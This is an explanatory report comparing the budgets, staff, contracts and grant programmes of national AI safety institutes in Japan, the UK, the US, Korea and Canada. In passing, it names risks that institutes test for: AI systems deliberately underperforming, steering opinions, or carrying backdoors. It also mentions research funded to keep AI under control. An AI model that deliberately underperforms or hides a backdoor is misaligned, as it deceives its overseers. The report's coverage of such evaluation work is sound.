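The Cabinet Office says the supplementary budget will let J-AISI develop evaluation tools "itself", while METI's plan has companies build them. Both can be true if J-AISI specifies the tools and owns the results. But the contractor's engineers would learn the most from building them, and J-AISI would need its own staff who could find mistakes in the code and update the tests for new models. A contractor that also sells AI systems may have a commercial interest in what the tests measure.

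### The Cabinet Office's verdict on Japan's capacity

The Cabinet Office supported its April 2026 verdict, that J-AISI could neither build evaluation tools nor carry out evaluations by itself, with two examples of work that J-AISI had released under its own name but that others had done:

- The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries.
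- NEC, a Japanese technology company, and other contractors developed a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information.

The tool is probably the evaluation software that J-AISI released in September 2025. In its annual report, J-AISI writes that "we developed" the software and does not mention NEC. Companies that wanted to follow J-AISI's two safety guides had struggled to turn them into concrete tests, so the software supplies test items, data and a program to run the tests. J-AISI published the source code so that companies could adapt it.

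If it is the same tool, J-AISI's list of publications is a poor measure of its in-house capacity, though it does show that J-AISI can commission something useful. In October 2025, about ten companies joined a task force to comment on the software, and J-AISI planned to use their suggestions for new features from fiscal 2026.

The Cabinet Office also found that nobody at J-AISI was testing whether AI systems malfunction on purpose or try to steer people's opinions. Nor was anyone looking for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let someone take control of a system. This work would be harder to contract out than a test for offensive language, because the results could reveal how to attack a system that the government uses.

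The Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI ended up producing only guides for companies. That is a little harsh, since J-AISI had also taken part in joint tests with foreign institutes. The Cabinet Office was also arguing for a larger institute, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But J-AISI's own annual report supports the main point, because it lists in-house evaluation among its plans.

### The case for relying on partner institutes

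J-AISI has partnership agreements with five organisations: IPA, RIKEN, AIST, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). These organisations already employ researchers and own laboratories that J-AISI would need years to match. AIST can study robots, for example, while the National Institute of Informatics works on Japanese language models. J-AISI could not cover all these subjects alone, because it has only about 20 full-time staff for everything from standards to security.

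Partnerships also avoid paying twice for the same expertise. If J-AISI hired a robotics team away from AIST, Japan would have no more robotics researchers than before, and the team might lose access to its equipment. Participants in the Cabinet Office's consultations argued for strengthening the whole network around J-AISI while preserving the variety of research at each laboratory.

J-AISI cannot tell its partners what to study. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute had failed to become a "control tower" for the national laboratories. A laboratory may have no researcher free when a new model needs an urgent test, or may prefer work that leads to a scientific paper. The Cabinet Office planned regular meetings with the partners and a survey of their projects to find gaps. It was also prepared to revise the partnership agreements.

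Companies also contribute to J-AISI's work. By March 2026, more than 30 organisations had joined its working group on practical trials, which has subgroups for robotics, healthcare, data quality and checking whether systems meet standards. A separate project, begun in October 2025, brings developers together to design safety benchmarks and prepare sample data. If these organisations take part at their own expense, J-AISI gets work that does not appear in its budget. The work also depends on which problems the companies want to solve.

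From fiscal 2026, the government wants to combine this network with evaluation by J-AISI itself. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, J-AISI would spend the first year building an evaluation environment with partners such as IPA and NICT, and evaluations would follow by fiscal 2028. J-AISI would start with language models from companies that have signed cooperation agreements, then move on to agents and physical AI. The tests would cover misuse such as making chemical and biological weapons.

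J-AISI would run these tests itself, mostly with benchmarks that companies and laboratories helped to make. This costs less than building everything alone, but it still requires evaluators who can run the tests and investigate unexpected results.

J-AISI also needs access to the models. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but the main points the Cabinet Office lists are sharing information, developing tests and discussing trends, and do not include testing models before release. A finished testbed could therefore go unused when an evaluation would be most useful.

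### Korea's own work, its consortium and Scale AI

Korea's institute does more of its own testing than Japan's, judging by its director's account of the models and services it has assessed. It can also use ETRI's laboratories. But it has only six evaluators for this work, so it too needs outside help.

On the day the institute opened, 24 Korean companies, universities and other organisations formed an AI safety consortium around it. The Asia Business Daily reported that the companies and universities each presented what they could contribute. These contributions sound like help in kind, such as engineers' time or test data, and the newspaper mentioned no membership fee or payment from the institute. The director wanted the consortium to share solutions so that safety rules would not hold companies back, which suggests that members expected practical advice in return.

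The partnership with Scale AI could be contracted work or an unpaid exchange of methods. The 2026 budget increase that Yoo reported was meant for both such partnerships and the institute's own testing, but the split between them is unknown.

The director wants specialist companies to take over some fields of evaluation, so the institute could spend more on contractors without hiring more than its current six evaluators.

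### The UK's staff, computing and contracts

The UK institute's own testing is easier to document. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

DSIT allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26. The institute's *Grants Manager*, an advertisement for a post in its grants team, lists a starting salary of £54,415 and an employer's pension contribution of £15,764. If each of the institute's staff of about 200 cost that much, pay and pensions would total £14 million a year. If each earned £145,000, the maximum below senior leadership, the total would be about £37 million, with pension contributions at the same rate. The actual figure is probably between these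 two, or 21% to 57% of the budget, before other employment costs.

The UK institute has not said how much its computing costs, but its research suggests that low-budget tests can mislead. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that the institute advises reading any estimate of a model's cyber risk together with the computing budget used to produce it. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed when evaluators let it make more attempts or work for longer. An institute that cannot pay for the extra computing may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

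The UK institute has its own testing teams but also buys evaluations from outside. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025), a contract award notice, records a £5 million (US$6.6 million) contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The contract covers research and evaluations on cyberattacks and on what AI systems can do without human help. The government received 18 bids and scored them 70% on quality and 20% on price.

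The contract's value was double the initial estimate of £2.5 million, and DSIT did not explain the increase. The notice does not give the contract's length, so the £5 million should not be counted as one year's spending. The contract does show that a strong institute can outsource work. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff who can check a contractor's work, while the Cabinet Office found that J-AISI outsourced work it could not do itself.

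### The UK's grant schemes

The UK institute has run three grant schemes. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes one of them, the Systemic Safety Grants, which fund research on risks to systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids. The government announced £8.5 million for the scheme, including £4 million for the first phase. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists 20 projects selected in that phase but doesn't list a second phase, so the other £4.5 million may not have been awarded under this name.

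In March 2025 the UK institute opened the £5 million Challenge Fund. Its grants of £50,000 to £200,000 pay for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and protection against misuse. The institute normally pays researchers monthly, after they have done the work and reported on agreed milestones. This gives it some of the control it would have over a contractor, although the researchers propose the projects.

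The Alignment Project is much larger than either scheme, and the institute shares the cost with other funders. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, another £12 million brought the total to £27 million (US$36 million) in February 2026. This total is more than the US centre received in its first three years.

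The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and chose 60 projects. The average grant was about £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Another pays economists to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. These projects may help future evaluators, but they do not test the latest models for the government.

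The government planned a second round for summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is therefore a one-off total, not an annual grant budget.

### How much of the Alignment Project is the institute's own money

The institute has not published how much of the £27 million comes from its own budget. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million to OpenAI and lists more than a dozen other supporters. They include Anthropic, Microsoft, charitable funders and two British public bodies, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Some of the £27 million is therefore public money from outside the institute's budget.

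The institute's share is at most about £20.9 million, the amount left after subtracting OpenAI's money and the up to C$1 million (about £0.5 million) that Canada promised. If the £12 million added in February came entirely from new partners, the institute's share is at most about £14.5 million, which is the original £15 million minus Canada's money. The true share is probably lower in both cases, because these sums include whatever the other supporters paid.

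The AI Security Institute pays for some projects directly. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that these projects last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general. The shorter period may reflect a need to spend the money before the fiscal year ended in March 2026.

Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. CIFAR (2025) lists these in addition to the original £15 million. Researchers can use the credits to run experiments, but the institute could not spend them on salaries or its own tests.

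According to the job advertisement, the three schemes enabled "over £34 million in 2025 funding". The two smaller schemes total only £9 million, so the figure must include most of the £27 million in the Alignment Project. The £34 million did not all come from the institute's own £66 million, because OpenAI and other supporters contributed part of it.

If all the grants fell in one fiscal year, the institute's own contribution would be between £9 million and £29.9 million, or 14% to 45% of its budget. The low end assumes that the institute put nothing into the Alignment Project, and the high end assumes that only OpenAI and Canada helped it pay for the project. Neither assumption is true. Spreading the payments over two years would lower the annual share.

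The UK institute also spends some of its payroll on managing outside research. A small team designs the grant schemes, processes applications and checks progress, and the institute's scientists advise the funded researchers.

### Canada's money through CIFAR

Canada's C$1 million for the Alignment Project, 2% of the institute's five-year C$50 million, is the only payment through CIFAR with a known amount. CIFAR's total share must be larger if it is to run its own research programme, but any percentage would be a guess without a breakdown.

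The Government of Canada (2025) announced the partnership on 30 July, the day the UK opened applications. CIFAR describes the $1 million as support for Canadian research, although the headline of BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* could give the impression that the UK institute receives it for its own use. The money would pay for one Alignment Project grant of average size.

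BetaKit reported that the Canadian institute would contribute the money through CIFAR, so it probably comes out of the C$50 million. Some lists of the Alignment Project's supporters name both the Canadian institute and CIFAR, but for this contribution they are one source of money.

The National Research Council's 13 government-specified projects are closer to contracted work, but they have no published cost to compare with CIFAR's grants.

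### The US centre and its 200 companies

The US centre probably spends most of its US$10 million a year on staff. Assuming US$200,000 per person, including benefits, its 34 staff would cost US$6.8 million. J-AISI's annual report puts the US centre's staff at about 60, which would leave even less for anything else.

A large grant programme would be hard to fit into that budget. Neither the tasks that the Commerce Department gave the centre in 2025 nor the Cabinet Office's summary of its work includes grants. The centre is therefore unlikely to give many grants, though it may give small ones. NIST could also fund outside AI research from its own budget, but those grants would not count as the centre's spending.

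The centre's main outside resource may be the more than 200 companies in its joint research, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. They can offer engineers' time, data and access to models, which would cost far more than the centre could pay. The Cabinet Office did not estimate the value of these contributions or say whether the companies receive anything for them.

The companies may also benefit from helping to shape technical standards they will later have to meet. Their contributions could make the centre's work broader than one would expect from its budget, but the centre cannot redirect a company's engineers to an urgent test as it could its own staff.

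## The five institutes on a common scale

Japan's Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that J-AISI had "overwhelmingly" less money and fewer staff than the British and American institutes. That is right for the UK, but J-AISI had about as many staff as the US institute, and whether it had far less money depends on which Japanese budget one counts.

### The Cabinet Office's comparison

The Cabinet Office based its conclusion on the following figures, converting the foreign budgets at £1 = ¥200 and US$1 = ¥150.

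| | Japan | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including concurrent posts | More than 200 | About 30 |
| Money | ¥380 million, supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | £100 million, "initial budget" | US$10 million, fiscal 2024 |
| Money in yen | ¥380 million | About ¥20 billion | About ¥1.5 billion |

The staff figures do not support the conclusion about the US. J-AISI had 31 people, some of whom had other jobs, and the US centre had about 30, although that figure was two years old. The later count of 34 for the US centre makes little difference. Only J-AISI's estimate of about 60 people at the US centre would give the US a clear lead.

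The sums in the money row cover different periods: the Japanese and American sums are for one year, while the British £100 million was start-up money for several. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rates, J-AISI's ¥380 million is £1.9 million, so the British sum in the row is 53 times as large. The UK institute's annual budget of about £66 million is a fairer figure, and is 35 times J-AISI's. In US dollars, J-AISI's budget is $2.5 million, a quarter of the US centre's $10 million.

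The ¥8.8 billion supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 changes the result far more. At £44 million, or about US$59 million, it equals two-thirds of the UK institute's annual budget and almost six times the US centre's. The Cabinet Office described this money four pages after the table but left it out of the comparison. It may have wanted to show what J-AISI had worked with until then, and it was also making the case for a larger institute.

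Neither Japanese figure represents a normal year, so an average is more useful. The two supplementary budgets total ¥9.18 billion, and most of the work they fund falls in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Spread over those three years, they average ¥3.06 billion (US$20.5 million) a year, roughly a quarter of the UK institute's budget and twice the US centre's US$10 million. Much of the one-off ¥8.8 billion may go to outside contracts. Including any share of IPA's regular grant would raise the average, and excluding AIST's part would lower it.

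### The same budgets in US dollars

Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the US centre's funding for the year at about US$15 million. Congress provided US$10 million, and the rest comes from a US$10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The centre's annual funding could return to US$10 million when the loan runs out.

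Highways Magazine, a trade publication, reported that the £2 billion for the UK government's AI action plan covers the four fiscal years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The UK institute's £240 million is part of that sum, so it almost certainly covers the same four years. That averages £60 million a year, excluding the extra £120 million from the October 2026 Budget.

The table converts each amount at the average exchange rate for 2025. The last column uses purchasing-power rates, which the next part explains.

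| Institute | Amount | At 2025 exchange rates | At assumed purchasing-power rates | What the amount counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million | US$87 million | US$97 million | One year's budget |
| UK | £60 million | US$79 million | US$88 million | £240 million divided by four years |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion | US$59 million | US$93 million | One-off money, including AIST's part |
| Japan | ¥3.06 billion | US$20 million | US$32 million | Average of two supplementary budgets over three years |
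| US | US$15 million | US$15 million | US$15 million | Appropriation and half of the loan |
| Korea | ₩20.1 billion | US$14 million | US$25 million | All AI safety and trust work funded by the science ministry in 2026 |
| US | US$10 million | US$10 million | US$10 million | Appropriation only |
| Canada | C$10 million | US$7 million | US$8 million | Average of a five-year commitment |
| Japan | ¥380 million | US$2.5 million | US$4 million | Supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 |

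At these exchange rates, the UK institute ranks first whichever figures are used. Japan's could rank second or last. The Korean institute's rank is also uncertain, because it receives an unknown share of the ₩20.1 billion, but ETRI may pay some of its salaries from other funds.

The choice of exchange rate matters much less. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the UK's extra £120 million to US$161 million in October 2026, compared with US$158 million at the 2025 average rate. The Cabinet Office's rate for the pound was also within 2% of that average. Differences this small cannot explain a 35-fold gap, or even a twofold one.

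Dividing a multi-year total by year is a much larger source of error. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, an American comparison that the Center for AI Policy published before Korea's institute opened, assumes that the EU's initial budget covered five years because the Center found no stated period. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists €46.5 million in setup funding for the EU's AI Office. That would be €9.3 million a year over five years, or €23.3 million a year over two. The same uncertainty affects the UK's new £120 million.

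These older comparisons also do not fill the gaps for Japan, Korea and Canada. The Center for AI Policy found no announced budget for Japan. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a September 2024 survey of roles and funding by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left out Korea and Canada because neither had published enough detail.

### What the money can buy locally

A purchasing-power rate is the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods and services costs the same in two countries. If an office, a lunch and a train ticket cost less in Tokyo than in Washington at the market rate, a yen buys more in Japan than its dollar equivalent buys in the US.

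The table uses assumed rates of ¥95, ₩800, £0.68 and C$1.20 to the dollar. These are rounded for illustration and are not official rates for 2025. The calculation is the same as before. For Korea, ₩20.1 billion divided by 800 gives about US$25 million.

At these rates, the Korean figure is larger than the US centre's, even with the American loan included. Korea is ahead at any rate below ₩1,340 to the dollar, so the result does not depend on the exact rate assumed. At the market rate of about ₩1,421, the US centre leads by only 6%. However, the Korean figure covers the ministry's whole programme and the American figure covers a single centre, so the comparison does not show that Korea's institute has more money.

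Japan's ¥8.8 billion is almost as large as the UK's £66 million and exceeds the £60 million a year that the UK institute seems to have from 2026, though that order depends on the assumed prices. Japan's average of ¥3.06 billion is still far below both British figures, and Canada is still below the US centre.

Market exchange rates are a better guide than purchasing-power rates for an institute that spends mainly on computing, because renting advanced chips from an international cloud company costs much the same in Seoul as in London. Purchasing-power rates are better for an institute that spends mainly on salaries and rent. If half of each budget went on items sold at world prices, the ¥8.8 billion would be worth about US$76 million and the UK's £66 million about US$92 million.

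Local prices are also a poor guide to what it costs to hire AI specialists. All five institutes compete for them with AI companies, some of which recruit internationally. Low consumer prices in Tokyo do not help J-AISI much if a candidate can take a job in San Francisco.

### Why money per person misleads

Dividing budgets by staff seems to put large and small institutes on an equal footing. The results mostly reflect what each budget includes.

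| Institute | Calculation | Money per person |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million ÷ 200 staff | £330,000 (US$435,000) |
| UK | £66 million ÷ 100 technical staff | £660,000 (US$871,000) |
| US | US$15 million ÷ 34 staff | US$441,000 |
| Korea | ₩20.1 billion ÷ 30 researchers | ₩670 million (US$471,000) |
| Japan | ¥380 million ÷ 31 staff | ¥12 million (US$82,000) |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion ÷ 60 staff | ¥147 million (US$981,000) |
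| Canada | No staff count | – |

The last Japanese figure, ¥147 million per person, is the most misleading. It is based on J-AISI's target of 60 staff for fiscal 2026. It is also about seven times the highest salary on the institute's new specialist scale, because much of the money is for outside work. With the 31 people J-AISI had in early 2026, the figure would be ¥284 million each, so hiring more staff would make the institute look less well funded per person.

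The ¥380 million figure gives the opposite impression. It comes to ¥12 million per person, which is less than a middle-grade specialist's salary of ¥13.2 million and leaves nothing for computers or travel. J-AISI could operate on it because other budgets covered part of the work, including the salaries of people who held concurrent posts. The two figures for J-AISI differ by a factor of 12.

The UK, US and Korean budgets per staff member are similar, at US$435,000 to US$471,000, but this is partly a coincidence. The UK budget includes research grants, the US one includes a temporary loan, and the Korean one includes work by other organisations. Leaving out the loan reduces the US figure to US$294,000. Using J-AISI's estimate of 60 staff at the US institute, instead of 34, would reduce it further, to US$167,000.

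Transformer also reported that the UK institute had "almost six times the funding" and more than three times the staff of the US one. The funding ratio fits £66 million against US$15 million. The staff ratio could mean 200 people against about 60, which would give the British institute nearly twice as much money per person as the American one. It could also mean just over 100 technical staff against about 30, which would leave out about half of the British staff.

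Spending per person would be a useful comparison if each institute published its staff's pay, computing and travel costs and the number of full-time equivalent staff. None of the five has published all of these figures.

### Shares of national AI spending

Japan's initial AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion (US$3.4 billion). According to the Cabinet Office, ¥387.3 billion of this is for a new METI project to develop AI models that handle several kinds of data, for use in robots and other machines. The budget heading for AI governance totals ¥1.1 billion, or 0.2% of the total.

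That METI project accounts for 77% of the total. Without it, the total would be ¥115.4 billion and the governance share about 1%, with the same amount going to governance. A low share can therefore result from a large new industrial project as well as from cuts to safety work. The total also leaves out programmes whose AI spending the Cabinet Office could not isolate.

J-AISI has no separate line in that budget, so the ¥1.1 billion does not measure its funding. Its ¥8.8 billion comes from the economic package of November 2025. In instructions that the Cabinet Office reproduced in its April paper, Prime Minister Takaichi said the package contained more than ¥400 billion for AI. J-AISI and its partners received at most 2.2% of that money. The ¥8.8 billion is also 1.8% of the ¥502.7 billion, but that figure compares a supplementary budget with the following year's initial budget.

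South Korea's AI budget for 2026 is twice as large as Japan's initial one. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) puts it at ₩9.9 trillion (US$7.0 billion at the average 2025 exchange rate), almost three times the previous year's. The government's plans for the year included starting work on a national computing centre, obtaining advanced chips and completing a Korean foundation model. The science ministry's ₩20.1 billion for safety and trust is 0.2% of the total, and the institute's share must be smaller unless ETRI pays for much of its work.

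Korea's share also depends on which total is used. In 2026, the ministry was to spend about 141 times as much on models, computing and data as on safety, which implies roughly ₩2.8 trillion. Safety spending would equal 0.7% of that amount. The rest of the ₩9.9 trillion presumably pays for other kinds of AI work or belongs to other ministries.

| Country | Safety money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
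| Japan | ¥1.1 billion for AI governance | ¥502.7 billion, initial AI budget for fiscal 2026 | 0.2% |
| Japan | Up to ¥8.8 billion for J-AISI and partners | More than ¥400 billion, AI measures in the economic package | At most 2.2% |
| Korea | ₩20.1 billion for safety and trust | ₩9.9 trillion, AI budget for 2026 | 0.2% |
| UK | £240 million for the institute | £2 billion, AI action plan over four years | 12% |
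| US | Up to US$10 million for the centre | US$55 million, NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026 | Up to 18% |
| Canada | C$50 million for the institute | C$2.4 billion, AI package of April 2024 | 2% |

The UK's share of 12% is 60 times Korea's, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much priority each government gives safety. The £2 billion reported by Civil Service World covers a single action plan, and Britain also funds AI research through other budgets. The American share is even less comparable. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* (2026) reported that Congress would provide US$55 million for AI research at NIST, including up to US$10 million for the centre. The US$55 million excludes military AI and all spending by other agencies.

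Canada's C$2.4 billion comes from *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, an analysis by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto. That figure covers a package of new commitments, not all federal spending on AI. The Japanese and Korean totals are the closest to national AI budgets, but the two countries use different rules about what to include.

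### Size, access and results

The UK institute has the best published record of testing new models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. According to The Indian Express, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety tests, and it published findings six days after the announcement. It may have started testing before the announcement, so the work may have taken longer than six days.

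A large budget helps with this kind of work. The institute's tests include a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Staff have to build such a network before a new model arrives, and they need enough computing power to run the attack many times. An institute that can only start recruiting or buying equipment once it has access to the model would take much longer to test it.

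But the US centre also gets access to unreleased models, with a fraction of the money. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and according to Transformer it has also made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It seems to have tested Mythos itself. CNA reported in October that the centre has a role in the government's plans for testing advanced models before deployment. The centre's budget is too small to explain this access. The developers are American companies with good reason to cooperate with the government that regulates their exports and buys their products.

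The UK institute's loss of access supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, whose annual budget had not been cut since the Mythos tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on gaps in AI governance, notes that the institute "cannot compel disclosure". The UK also has no rule requiring that Parliament be told when a developer refuses access. Another £120 million will pay for more tests but does not give the institute that power or create such a rule.

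Money could still affect what an institute finds once it has access. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model, list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. That is some evidence that a larger team has an advantage, but it is not conclusive. The Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, and developers do not have to credit every tester, so the centre may have found problems that remain secret.

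The US centre seems to have little influence on government decisions. Its director reportedly received a briefing on what Mythos could do, but Transformer wrote that senior White House and Treasury figures had much more say in the decision to restrict exports of the model. The UK institute has closer links to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links depend on appointments and trust, which a larger budget would not automatically give the US centre.

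The Cabinet Office blamed Japan's lack of in-house evaluation on a shortage of staff and money. Lack of money is a plausible explanation for the period before 2026, when J-AISI's only identifiable budget was a quarter of the US centre's. Lack of staff is a weaker one, since the US and Korean institutes have tested models with about 30 people each. The work staff are assigned to matters more than their number. Korea has six evaluators, while much of J-AISI's staff worked on guidelines, standards and coordination.

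J-AISI's international work shows that a small institute can contribute without matching Britain's spending. It led joint testing by the international network of AI safety institutes. This testing lets members compare methods and test models in several languages. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the American think tank CSIS, lists all five countries among the network's initial members. However, the network cannot give J-AISI access to a model that the developer has shared with only one government.

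Published comparisons do not establish how much an institute's size matters. In its summary of the 2024 study of the first institutes, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grouped Japan with the UK and the US because all three had set up technical government bodies with similar mandates. That makes them reasonable to compare, but it does not measure their results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies from November, rates countries on whether they have a safety research institution and dedicated funding, have published a risk report since 2024, and take part in joint evaluations. Each criterion is yes-or-no, so a country with ¥380 million for its institute can score as well as one with £66 million a year.
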